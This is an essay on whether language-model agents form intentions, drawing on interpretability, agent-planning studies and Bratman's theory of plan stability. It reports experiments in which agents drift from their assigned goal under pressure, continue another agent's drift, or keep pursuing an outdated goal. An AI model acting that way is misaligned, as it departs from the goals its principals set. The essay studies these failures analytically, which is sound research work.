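Commitment is the weakest point in the case for calling these representations intentions. At the end of the first line, Claude represents "habit" as well as "rabbit", and both affect what it writes next. The model then picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so it might end the next line with "rabbit" on only seven attempts out of ten. Williams concludes that these representations bias the outcome without settling it. Overall, he finds that they resemble intentions in several ways, but that none has all the properties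 of an intention.

### Keeping a second option open

Friedman and Duede doubt that the presence of "habit" counts against commitment. People who have settled on a plan often keep a fallback in mind, and it can affect how they carry out the plan. For example, a traveller who is settled on going to Rome may still buy a refundable ticket in case her meeting moves to Milan.

Their reply shows that a model with two active options could be committed, but not that it is. An undecided traveller might also buy a refundable ticket to Rome. To tell the two travellers apart, we could offer each a slightly cheaper ticket to Milan. The undecided traveller should start comparing the cities, while the settled one should normally ignore the offer. Williams's evidence about "habit" concerns whether the model has settled on one option, but does not test whether anything in the model resists reconsideration,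 which is the other part of commitment.

The random choice of words is harder to reconcile with commitment. If the model's internal state gives "rabbit" a probability of 70 per cent and "habit" 30 per cent, the choice is not settled until one of them is written. The written word then constrains the rest of the text, but whether text can function as an intention is a separate question. This objection would be much weaker if the probability of "rabbit" were close to 100 per cent several words in advance.

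### Telling a slip from a choice

An agent with an intention can compare what it did with what it meant to do. Researchers at Anthropic tested for something like this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). They put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. When they also inserted a representation of "bread" into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

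The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on whether the word suited the conversation. This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model uses an earlier internal state to judge its own output.

However, another experiment in the same study shows that a model can have something in mind without intending to say it. The researchers told a model to think about aquariums while it wrote an unrelated sentence, and its activations represented aquariums although the sentence did not mention them. One could record the activations for "bread" in the same way, while the model was writing about something else, and insert them before the misplaced reply. If the model still accepted the word as intentional, the original result would show only that it checks whether it had the word in mind.

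The ability is also unreliable. In a related test, the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Even under the best conditions, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time. The "bread" test also concerns a reply that is already finished, so it cannot show whether the earlier state would have survived new information.

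### Whether internal evidence is enough

Goldstein and Levinstein ask the broader question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think having these requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They draw five conditions for representation from different philosophical theories. The internal states should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They argue that language models meet all five, citing evidence such as the Othello experiment.

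They are less sure about dispositions to act. They think the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals, and they find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. This second requirement matters more for intentions, because a belief could meet all five conditions on representation. The Othello model represents where the pieces are, but that doesn't mean it has settled on its next move.

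Friedman and Duede object to the usual way of looking for mental states in models, which is to list the features of a belief or an intention and then search for an internal representation that has them. They call this method too fragile, because different mental states can share most of the features on the list. Their example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A traveller may leave early on the assumption that the train will be late, without believing that it will. If less depended on her arriving on time, she might drop the assumption, even with the same evidence. A probe for what a model treats as true could respond to both states. To separate them, researchers have to vary what is at stake and observe what the model does.

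The same problem arises with intentions. A representation of "rabbit" might be an intention to write the word, a prediction that it will come up, or an association with carrots, and any of these could make the model more likely to write it.

Friedman and Duede support their view with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish change their electric fields to avoid interfering with one another. Scientists first studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They then learned from watching the fish hunt that signals over a wide area usually come from other fish and narrow ones from prey. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers likewise to begin by observing what language models do across many conversations, varying the prompts, the tools and the amount of history available.

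Their objection is strong against probes alone but weaker against steering and patching experiments, which measure what the model goes on to write. But most of those experiments cover only couplets and one-line answers, so they provide little evidence about how the same representation would work elsewhere. Behaviour alone is not enough to show an intention either, because an agent that keeps choosing the same option afresh can look committed.

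In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study both the behaviour and the internal representations of a language-model agent that moves across a grid towards a goal. The setting is promising because the agent has to act over many steps. But to test commitment as well as goal-directedness, the grid would need a second goal that sometimes became the better one, as in the restaurant game Cheng and colleagues gave to people.

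### A test for resistance

None of these experiments tests whether an internal state keeps a model from reconsidering a choice it has made. To test that, a researcher would need a choice that lasts through a long task and that the model does not write down, since the model could reread a written choice.

Suppose a language-model agent is planning a trip and must pick between two equally good hotels, A and B. The researcher tells it to choose one without naming it, work on the flights and meetings for a few thousand tokens, and then book the hotel. Over many runs, the researcher records the activations halfway through and subtracts the average for runs that end with B from the average for runs that end with A. Because the hotels are equally good and the researcher shuffles their names and order, the difference should reflect the agent's choice rather than the hotels' merits. If this difference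 predicts the booking in new runs, steering the agent with it should change which hotel the agent books. Otherwise, the agent has probably not chosen yet, which would leave no plan state to test.

Halfway through the task, the agent receives a message that B has cut its price. In some runs, the researcher holds the representation of A fixed, restoring it at every later token so that the message cannot overwrite it. In others, the researcher removes the representation by setting the activations midway between the averages for A and B. The researcher also varies the size of the price cut.

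To measure resistance to reconsideration here, the researcher should record whether the agent deliberates again, for example by looking up both hotels. The final booking would be a poor measure because, with the representation of A held in place, the agent might book A even after concluding that B was better. A probe trained on the agent's original deliberation could help to detect a comparison that the agent does not write out.

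These invented figures show how often the agent might compare the hotels again:

| Price cut at B | Representation of A removed | A held fixed, if it only biases the booking | A held fixed, if it works like an intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| £50 | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| £200 | 95% | 95% | 90% |

If the representation only biases the booking, the agent reconsiders its choice equally often with or without it. If the representation works like an intention, the agent ignores small price cuts but still responds to large ones. If the agent never compares the hotels again, however cheap B becomes, the researcher should ask a copy of the agent what B now costs, in case the intervention stopped the agent from taking in the message about the new price.

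If the researcher replaces the representation of A with that of B, the agent should resist price cuts at A instead. This would show that the resistance depends on the plan and not on a general reluctance to deliberate. Running the task without holding anything fixed would test whether the agent can change its plan when it has good reason to. Repeating the test with the message 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens after the choice would show how long the resistance lasts.

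## Whether the written plans of language-model agents work as intentions

A language-model agent can write a choice down and read it again later, so it does not have to carry the choice in its activations for thousands of tokens. Many agents write a plan or task list for this purpose. A written plan is much easier to find and inspect than a representation inside a network, but an agent that has written "book hotel A" may not be settled on booking it.

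### How an agent uses its plan

A program runs the agent by calling a language model repeatedly. Each time, it sends the model one long text containing the instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools, and a record of what the agent has done and seen so far. The model replies with some reasoning and an action, such as a search for flights. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, for "reasoning and acting".

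Suppose a booking agent first writes a list of three tasks: find a flight that lands before 6 p.m., book a hotel near the office, and order a taxi. The list stays in the record, or the agent saves it in a file and rereads it from time to time. After booking the flight, the model sees the list along with the confirmation and should move on to the hotel, but nothing in the basic loop forces it to. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a plan only "advisory". The model chooses each action based on the whole record, and the plan becomes a smaller part of that record as search results and error messages pile up.

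A designer can strengthen the plan's influence by having the program repeat the plan every few steps or give the model one step at a time. The plan can also get lost, because some programs compress the older parts of the record when it grows too long. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, warns that this compression can silently erase information.

### Settling a question

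Agents differ in how much they decide before they act. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game in which an agent has to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms, knowing which room the coin is in but not how the rooms connect. An "aggressive" agent guesses the missing connections, plans the whole route and replans only when a move fails. A "conservative" agent plans only as far as it has seen, for example a move into the next unexplored room. The models were Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

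The two kinds of agent reached the coin about equally often. Without any information about the layout, the aggressive agents made far more failed moves than the conservative agents and needed only slightly fewer calls to the model. Some aggressive agents received accurate statistics, such as that one room was west of another in 83 per cent of the floor plans. These agents needed about 40 per cent fewer calls than the conservative ones, but they still made more failed moves, because a route that relies on four independent guesses, each 83 per cent likely to be right, has only a 47 per cent chance of working. A hybrid that planned aggressively until it had failed a certain number of times, then conservatively, could often keep both failures and calls low.

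The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of committing early from the benefit of knowing more. The prompts also told each agent how far to commit, so the experiment measures the effects of commitment but doesn't show how committed these models would be without such instructions.

An aggressive plan did settle the route until a move failed, but this was because the program carried out the whole plan without calling the model between moves. In the basic ReAct loop, the program calls the model after every action, and the model can make a new choice each time.

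### Ruling out options

Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix bugs in real software. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The agent's designers, not the agent itself, wrote the standard plan, which is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

Even without a plan, the agents followed much of the standard procedure, which they had probably learned in training. An agent may therefore do what its plan says, but not because of the plan. Removing a single step gave better evidence that the plan's text affects what agents do. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small took that step less consistently than they did with no plan. The incomplete plan apparently acted much like a filter, discouraging a step they would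 otherwise have taken.

It was a weak filter, because both models still sometimes reproduced the bug. When another version of the plan moved this step after the patch, Devstral-small often kept to its usual order. The runs also do not show whether the models skipped the missing step without considering it, as a filter requires, or considered it and decided against it.

### Finding the means

Written plans are better at making an agent work out the means to its ends, at least when the program running the model helps. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested web agents on 104 tasks. A language model first wrote a plan of subgoals, such as adding the highest-rated activity to a wish list. The model then had to work out the clicks and searches for each subgoal, and another model call checked whether it had succeeded. If a subgoal kept failing, the model could continue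 from the last successful one or write a new plan.

The plans were partial, and the model often could not fill the gaps. Even with plans based on human experts' annotations, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4 per cent of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3 per cent. One round of replanning raised GPT-5-nano's success rate substantially, although the new plans matched the human ones less closely than before. By then the agent had explored the website and could write steps it was able to carry out, which is a good reason to leave some details for later.

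An agent that cannot find any means to an end should give up the end. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* with 50 planning tasks, ten of them impossible. In one of these, a robot had to move balls but could never pick one up. The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 per cent). They declared a possible task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

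The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. None was trained for long reasoning, so newer models may do much better. When the models acted step by step and failed to recognise an impossible task, an illegal move ended the attempt about nine times in ten. They usually had little opportunity to persist with a hopeless plan, so the result is better evidence that they did not recognise that the task was impossible than that they held on to their plans for too long.

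### Controlling what the agent does

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether agents carry out plans that they wrote themselves. A model wrote a plan, and the program added it to the record of an ordinary ReAct agent. A checking program then looked for each step of the plan among the agent's actions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which Qwen3.6-35B carried out all the steps it could check in the right order:

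| Type of task | Up to 3 steps in the plan | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 67% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 62% | 32% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 66% | 59% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
| Fixing software | 48% | 22% | 14% | 6% | 4% |

The other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, also followed short plans more often than long ones. This pattern could arise even if a plan kept its influence throughout the task, because missing a single step counts as a failure and a longer plan has more steps to miss. If an agent had a constant 77 per cent chance of following each step, it would complete about 31 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 18 per cent with six or seven, and 10 per cent with eight to ten. These figures are close to the Mind2Web results.

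The exact percentages are also uncertain. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement with each other was low, only slightly higher than their agreement with the checking program. Some departures from a plan may have been sensible, such as skipping the search for an object the agent has already found.

Merely having a plan in the record made little difference to success. DeepSeek completed 44 per cent of the household tasks without a plan and 48 per cent with one. Oota and colleagues also tried programs that enforced the plan's structure. The best of these raised DeepSeek's success rate to 92 per cent, but it did so by carrying out several candidate plans and choosing the best result. A fairer comparison is with a program that made the agent follow one fixed plan:

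| Household tasks completed | No plan | Plan as text | Fixed plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 48% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 54% | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11% | 15% | 52% |

Enforcing the plan helped Gemma a great deal but Qwen hardly at all. Gemma may need more help than Qwen to keep to a plan, or the program that enforced the plan may have helped Gemma in another way, such as by giving it simpler prompts.

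In the planning theory, control also includes keeping track of progress. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the best model solved 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance, but the best agent acting step by step solved only 40 per cent. The agents had enough time to write the same plan first and then carry it out, so the step-by-step setting did not prevent them from doing as well. They checked the state of the world before only 7.3 per cent of their actions.

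Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare these agents to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, which finish one plan before deliberating again. The comparison seems misleading because, by the researchers' account, these agents probably committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. Like bold agents, they didn't look around for changes, but they lacked the complete plan that could make this worthwhile.

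### Staying closed

These experiments measure whether agents depart from their plans, not whether they reconsider them. An agent could compare every hotel again at each step and still book the one in its plan. Designers have some reason to think a written plan alone is not stable enough, since Tewari cites a proposal for hand-tuned guards to stop agents from switching back and forth between alternatives.

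Oota and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of fixed and revisable plans. One of their programs never replanned, while another let the model revise the rest of the plan after each step. Across four sets of tasks and three models, the agent that could revise did better in seven of twelve comparisons, and several differences were small. As in Tileworld, neither rule was always better. But the programs imposed both rules, so the comparison provides no evidence that a written plan makes a model reluctant to reconsider.

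Sometimes an agent should reconsider only part of its plan. Suppose it has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered the remaining ones by rating. If the user says "also check the reviews", the agent can keep all this work. If the user says "I'd rather be near the airport", it can keep the search but must redo both filters, because it applied the rating filter to hotels in the wrong place.

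Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, compared two ways of deciding which earlier results to keep when a user changes a request. GPT-4o achieved 44 per cent of the possible savings over starting again when it judged each result separately, and 90 per cent when it only identified the kind of change and ordinary code worked out which results depended on it. Chowdhury proves that a judge that sees only the requirement behind each result cannot always decide correctly. For example, the requirement for four stars stays the same when the location changes, but the old list of four-star hotels is now useless. A task list written as plain text may leave out these dependencies, whereas IRMA stores each sub-plan under the end it serves.

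Another of Chowdhury's experiments suggests that a good list can help a great deal. GPT-5 agents had to continue a task after the user changed the request. When they had their earlier work and the full record, they passed 11 per cent of the tests, the same as when they started over. When the program kept the work but replaced the record with a list of what was done and what remained, they passed 52 per cent. The list may have helped by making clear what was settled, or the agents may have done better because they no longer saw the old request.

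### Dropping a sound plan and clinging to a broken one

An agent can fail by abandoning a plan or goal it should keep, or by sticking to one it should give up. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, observed both failures in a stock-trading simulation. They told agents to maximise profit, then sent them messages pressing them to reduce emissions instead. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. An older model, GPT-4o mini, drifted from it.

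The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

To test the opposite failure, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its instructions to reducing emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, and so did Claude when it could reason before acting. However, the researchers edited the original instructions instead of announcing the change in a new message, so the record made it look as if the model had disobeyed its instructions from the start. People don't usually learn about a new goal this way.

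Liu and colleagues found that a bad step in a plan can also leave an agent stuck. In 31 cases, a model reliably fixed a bug without the standard plan but not with it. The plan required the model to reproduce the bug before fixing it. Typically, the model wrote an incorrect test, then kept changing its patch but never passed the test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although it may have seen the solution in training.

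People often stick with a failing plan because they have already invested in it. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this tendency. Either the model or a predecessor invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions. The model then saw the results and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. After bad results, it gave the original division $4.65 million on average if it had made the first investment itself, and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. It was slightly less willing to continue when it was responsible for the first choice, the opposite of what the original study found in people. Other models may behave differently, since Molinaro and colleagues found that models varied in how closely they matched people's persistence in the fishing game.

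Barkett and colleagues got o4-mini to persist by changing the social situation. When two copies deliberated as equals, they increased their commitment to the failing division in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one was in charge. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for over twenty years and whose stock options depended on it, and it gave that division 69 per cent of the money on average. Given those personal incentives, the model may have been playing a selfish character rather than sticking to a plan for its own sake.

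The same mechanism might explain both failures. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they receive, so an agent may do more of whatever its record shows it doing. It would then drop a sound plan after a series of departures from it, and keep following a broken one after a series of steps that followed it. Qwen3 fits this explanation because it continued both another agent's drift and its own pursuit of an outdated goal. In a related experiment, models that took over from GPT-4o mini drifted more after 32 steps of pursuing a temporary goal than after 16. All four models that Liu and colleagues tested also fixed more bugs when a program reminded them of the plan every five steps.

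But Gemini 2.5 Flash continued another agent's drift and still readily adopted a new goal when its own instructions changed. And o4-mini moved money away from the division it had chosen, although its earlier investment was in the text. A tendency to continue patterns also does not explain how an agent first goes wrong, though it may explain why the agent fails to recover. *The Horizon Gap* reports that in Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens, every model sometimes fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered.

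Some agents also persist because they do not detect that their plan has failed. Aghzal and colleagues found that about a third of GPT-5-nano's actions had no effect on the web page, and that about a tenth of its failures involved repeating an action more than three times. The tendency to continue patterns is therefore probably one cause of both failures but not the only one. An experimenter could test its importance by replacing the record with a short, accurate summary, as Chowdhury did. The summary should reduce both failures if the record causes them, but it should not help an agent that cannot tell whether an action has worked.

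### A diary or an instruction

People also keep plans outside their heads. Someone writes "dentist, Tuesday, 3 p.m." in her diary and forgets about it. When she reads the entry on Tuesday morning, she arranges to leave work early without reconsidering whether to see the dentist. The entry alone is not an intention, but together with her habit of treating her diary as settled, it does what an intention does. Perhaps a language-model agent's written plan and the model together realise an intention in the same way. IRMA's store of adopted plans is also just data, and it counts as a store of intentions because of how the rest of the program uses it.

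On a less generous reading, the written plan is an instruction that the model interprets anew at each step. It resembles a colleague's note suggesting a visit to the dentist. The reader weighs the note against everything else she knows, and it may influence her every time she reads it without settling whether she will go.

The model does not start entirely afresh at each step. In most language models, the activations for the words of a plan depend only on those words and the text before them, so later messages can change how the model uses these activations but not the activations themselves. Rereading a plan is also compatible with being settled on it, since the woman has to interpret her diary entry too. Being settled depends mainly on whether the reader treats the matter as closed by default.

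When the program only adds a plan to the record, the evidence favours the instruction reading. Such plans influence what agents do, but agents often skip or reorder the steps, and nobody has shown that the plans make them less likely to reconsider. The diary reading is more plausible when the program enforces the plan, if we count the program as part of the agent. But if the program never lets the model change the plan, the plan is more like the ropes that held Ulysses. An enforced plan is closer to an intention if the agent can reopen it for a good reason.

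Authorship is another problem for the diary reading. A person would not keep the appointments in a stranger's diary, but some of the models in Menon and colleagues' study continued a course that another agent had begun. These models may not distinguish their own decisions from other text in the record. If so, the text could still be a plan state, but it would be harder to say that the agent itself had decided on the plan.

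An experimenter could compare the two readings directly by giving one copy of an agent its own plan to book hotel A, a second copy the same plan as a colleague's suggestion, and a third copy only the facts about the hotels. The experimenter would then lower a rival hotel's price slightly. If the first copy compares the hotels again as often as the third, its plan has not settled which hotel to book. If the first copy compares them again less often than both of the others, it treats its own plan as more than advice.

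### Whether the agent lasts long enough to intend

Perrier and Bennett (2025) make a more basic objection in *Position*, arguing that something counts as an agent only if we can identify it as the same agent over time, and that language-model agents do not reliably meet this condition. An intention has to last from the decision to the action, so if nothing in these agents lasts that long, they cannot have intentions.

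Perrier and Bennett point out that a language model is stateless, meaning it stores nothing between calls. It has access to an earlier commitment only if the program sends it the text again. Its replies are also partly random, and small changes in wording can alter them a great deal. In their view, adding a memory does not solve the problem, because the memory is only more text for the model to read and the model itself never changes. They make the same objection to planning modules, which produce text that stands in for a state, and say that one contradictory token can undo the whole plan.

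Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies are inconsistent too. They reply that a person goes on existing however others describe her, that stable legal practices hold a company together, and that an ordinary computer program relies on its fixed code, whereas a language-model agent has nothing comparable to keep it stable.

The best reply is that the agent includes the program and the record as well as the model, and this larger system does have a state. Booking a flight changes its record, which affects what it does next. If legal records and practices outside any employee's head can give a company continuity, it is hard to see why files and a program could not do the same for a language-model agent.

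Bratman's work offers another reply. Perrier and Bennett cite him in support of their continuity condition, but he argues that plans help create continuity by connecting what a person decides now with what she does later. An agent can therefore have plans before it has all its continuity, and the plans may supply some of what is missing if they actually guide later action.

Randomness is a more serious problem, but only after the agent has made its choice. Two copies of a booking agent may pick different hotels, and each can still be settled on its choice. But an agent with a 1 per cent chance of departing from its plan at each step will keep to the plan throughout only about 61 per cent of 50-step tasks. Perrier and Bennett accept that the size of such effects is largely an empirical question.

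They also suspect that any method of making these agents more stable will make them less versatile. A partial plan can limit this loss because it fixes some matters and leaves others open. For example, a program could let the model reconsider its choice of flight only if the airline cancels that flight, but leave the model free to decide how the traveller gets to the airport.

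## Whether it is rational to keep a plan one would not choose afresh

Suppose you decided last week to go to the theatre tonight instead of a piano concert. When you arrive, the tickets cost more than you expected, though you have enough money with you. If you thought about the evening afresh, you would now choose the concert, but you buy a theatre ticket anyway because that was the plan. This example, adapted from Bratman's 1992 article on the stability of intentions, raises a puzzle about how any agent that keeps its plans by default can be rational in doing A because it settled on A earlier, when a fresh look would favour B.

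### Bootstrapping

The simplest answer is that your decision gave you an extra reason to go to the theatre, but then you could make any slightly worse option the better one just by deciding on it. Suppose the play is now worth 7 units to you and the concert 8. If deciding on something added 2 units to its value, the play would be worth 9, and you should see it.

Philosophers use the term bootstrapping for supposedly creating a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it. Bratman discussed the problem in a 1981 article, according to Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, objects that adopting a pointless, stupid or harmful end cannot give anyone a reason to pursue it. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) gives the example of a would-be murderer, who does not acquire a reason to poison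 his victim by making the killing his goal. Sobel adds in *Instrumental Rationality* that if adopting an end automatically gave people a reason to pursue it, then in a sense nobody could get the answer wrong when deliberating.

The objection applies only to the decision itself. Decisions often have effects that change an agent's reasons in ordinary ways. Raz imagines choosing between two films when the case for each is equally good. Once you have bought a ticket for one, you have a better reason to see it. The puzzle is what reason, if any, the decision gives you to see that film when you have not bought a ticket and nobody is waiting for you.

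Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, separates how decisions affect our reasons from how they affect the rationality of what we do. A decision might make it rational to go to the theatre without adding to the reasons for going. Bratman's solution is of this kind.

### When a fresh look is worth the trouble

Bratman begins with what you might learn after planning to go to the theatre rather than a concert. If you learn that the theatre is closed, you have to reconsider, because you cannot rationally intend to do something you believe you cannot do. If you learn that the play is even better than you thought, you normally have no reason to reconsider. The difficult cases involve news that weakens your reasons for choosing the theatre without ruling it out. For example, the theatre tickets may cost more than you expected, the concert tickets may cost less, or you may hear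 about a string quartet you could see instead.

In these cases, Bratman asks whether you would change your mind if you reconsidered, and whether the improvement would make up for the trouble of reconsidering. Besides the time spent thinking, that trouble includes reworking other plans you have fitted around this one. If you have arranged dinner near the theatre and a lift home, then to go to a concert instead you would have to check whether it fits these arrangements and work out a new way to get back.

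Suppose that reconsidering loses you 2 units and the concert is worth 8:

| Theatre tickets | Value of the play now | Choice after a fresh look | Gain from changing | Is it worth reconsidering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly dearer than expected | 9 | play | none | no |
| Dearer | 7 | concert | 1 | no |
| Much dearer | 4 | concert | 4 | yes |

When the play is worth 7, it is rational to see it even though you would choose the concert if you were deciding from scratch. Your decision settled the question without making the play any better, and you would lose more by reopening it than you could gain. The repair robot Rosie was in the same position when it could have fitted its new picture tube without stopping to compare its options.

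This solution works only until you reconsider. If you do, and conclude that the concert is better by 1 unit, you have already lost the 2 units to the effort of reconsidering. Going to the theatre will not bring them back, so you should now go to the concert unless changing your plans takes further effort.

### Judging the habit instead of the occasion

Because people usually reconsider, or don't, out of habit, Bratman proposes a two-tier account. A habit of reconsideration is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on satisfying the agent's desires is good enough; it need not be the best possible habit. Not reconsidering on a particular occasion is reasonable if it results from a reasonable habit. If forming the intention was also reasonable, then so is carrying it out.

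This goes further than the argument from effort. You can be reasonable in going to the theatre even when reconsidering would have been worth the effort, if a good habit kept you from noticing how much better the concert had become.

Bratman also counts a habit's effects on coordination with other people and with oneself. Someone starting to write a book, for example, can more easily justify the early sacrifices if she knows she will not treat every difficulty as an excuse to reconsider.

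The two-tier account faces an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism. Rule utilitarians judge an act by whether it follows rules that have good consequences. Suppose you made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking it would now have the best consequences. A rule utilitarian would tell you to keep it, because a rule of keeping promises generally has good consequences. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship". If you accept the rule only because of its consequences, it seems irrational to ignore the consequences of breaking it in this case.

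Now suppose you are outside the theatre and would obviously do much better to go to the concert, even counting the trouble of changing your plans. Your habit of keeping plans is good only because it usually helps you get what you want, so it is hard to see why you should follow it when it clearly doesn't help.

Bratman thinks a good habit would normally include an exception for obvious cases, but he can't guarantee it, because a habit without the exception might sometimes have better consequences. So he restricts the two-tier account. If it is obvious to an agent that she would gain by reconsidering, she has to reconsider, just as she would if she learned that her plan was impossible. The only exception is when she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement.

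The restriction makes good sense when the habit is meant to save effort, because by the time a gain is obvious, the agent has done most of the thinking and has little effort left to save. It is harder to defend when the habit is meant to aid coordination, because other people may rely more on an agent that keeps its appointments even when it would obviously gain by breaking one. The condition about distrust may matter a great deal for some artificial agents. GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal in the trading simulation under pressure from other messages, so an agent built on it would have reason to doubt a sudden impression that another goal was obviously better.

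### Bratman's positions and a delivery robot

Bratman distinguishes six views of how stable an intention should be. These are five of them:

- **Interim report.** An intention is only as stable as the reasons for the intended act. This is the view that Davidson's comparison of intentions with interim reports suggests.
- **Interim report plus costs.** It can also be reasonable to keep an intention because reconsidering it would take more effort than it was worth.
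- **Two-tier account based on costs.** Agents should have habits that make them reconsider, as far as possible, only when it is worth the effort. They should also reconsider whenever a gain is obvious.
- **Two-tier account with coordination.** This adds the effects of a habit on the agent's ability to coordinate, and is Bratman's own view.
- **Intrinsic stability.** Intentions resist reconsideration because of what they are, whether or not this has good consequences.

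The remaining view drops the exception for obvious gains, and Bratman conjectures that it may suit the design of artificial agents.

To compare these positions, suppose a delivery robot is taking a parcel to an office when it receives a request to bring a cable to a meeting room. It would do better to take the cable first, but it finishes the delivery. Comparing the two errands would have lost it 3 units. There are three versions of the case:

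- **Small gain.** Taking the cable first would have been better by 2 units.
- **Hidden gain.** It would have been better by 10 units, because 40 people are waiting for the cable. The robot has the room bookings in its memory, but it would have had to deliberate to connect them with the request. Its quick test for when to reconsider did not detect the gain.
- **Obvious gain.** It would have been better by 10 units, and this was obvious to the robot from the request. The robot had no reason to distrust its judgement.

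| | Small gain | Hidden gain | Obvious gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | no grounds to finish | no grounds to finish | no grounds to finish |
| Interim report plus costs | reasonable to finish | should have reconsidered | should have reconsidered |
| Either two-tier account | reasonable if the test is good | reasonable if the test is good | should have reconsidered |
| Intrinsic stability | some grounds to finish | some grounds to finish | some grounds to finish |

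The two-tier accounts can differ on whether the robot's test is good. Suppose the test almost never lets the robot interrupt a delivery. The robot then misses many better errands, but the office staff can rely on its arrival times. The test may be too strict if we consider only the robot's own effort, but reasonable if we also count the benefit to the staff.

Bratman thinks the philosopher Michael Robins may have held the intrinsic view, since Robins described intentions as commitments to bring about what one intends. Bratman suspects this view leads to bootstrapping. If having a plan were itself a reason to carry it out, the robot would have some reason to finish a delivery it should never have accepted.

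### Whether incoherence is a fault

Bratman's account assumes that agents can manage their intentions badly. Several philosophers doubt that any special norms govern this.

Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows that she cannot buy it without making an offer, but says she has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not she ought to buy the car, but Raz denies that she has a reason to make her intentions coherent. He compares her with someone who discovers a contradiction in his beliefs. The discovery shows that at least one of the beliefs is false, but we all know that some of our beliefs are false, and the contradiction alone does not show which one to give up.

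Raz thinks the woman's failing is that she is not functioning properly as an agent. Functioning properly includes being able to stop deliberating, stick with a conclusion rather than keep changing one's mind, and re-examine it when appropriate. Failing to do so is a defect even if the result happens to be good, so if the woman avoids buying a terrible car because she never made an offer, she has been lucky.

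Raz would judge the robot by whether its way of reconsidering works properly. The robot may be working properly when it misses the hidden gain, since no test detects everything. A robot that kept turning round between two errands would be defective, however valuable the errands were. Raz explains the value of functioning well partly by the value of persons, which may not apply to a delivery robot. But he also points out that an agent with this defect is less likely to achieve its ends, and that does apply to the robot.

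Niko Kolodny goes further than Raz. According to *The Real Myth of Coherence*, he thinks it is a myth both that rationality requires coherence as such and that we always have reason to do what rationality requires. The suspicion is that coherence for its own sake is only what Kolodny calls "psychic tidiness". But he accepts that rationality requires people's attitudes to fit their own beliefs about their reasons. By this standard, the robot is irrational if it has concluded that it has most reason to take the cable but still intends to deliver the parcel first. If it has not reached that conclusion, it is not irrational merely because a fresh look would change its plan.

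Broome thinks rationality requires means-end coherence, which you can achieve either by intending the means or by giving up the end. Raz argues that if we had a reason to satisfy such requirements, we would also have a reason to take the means to any end we had, which would be bootstrapping.

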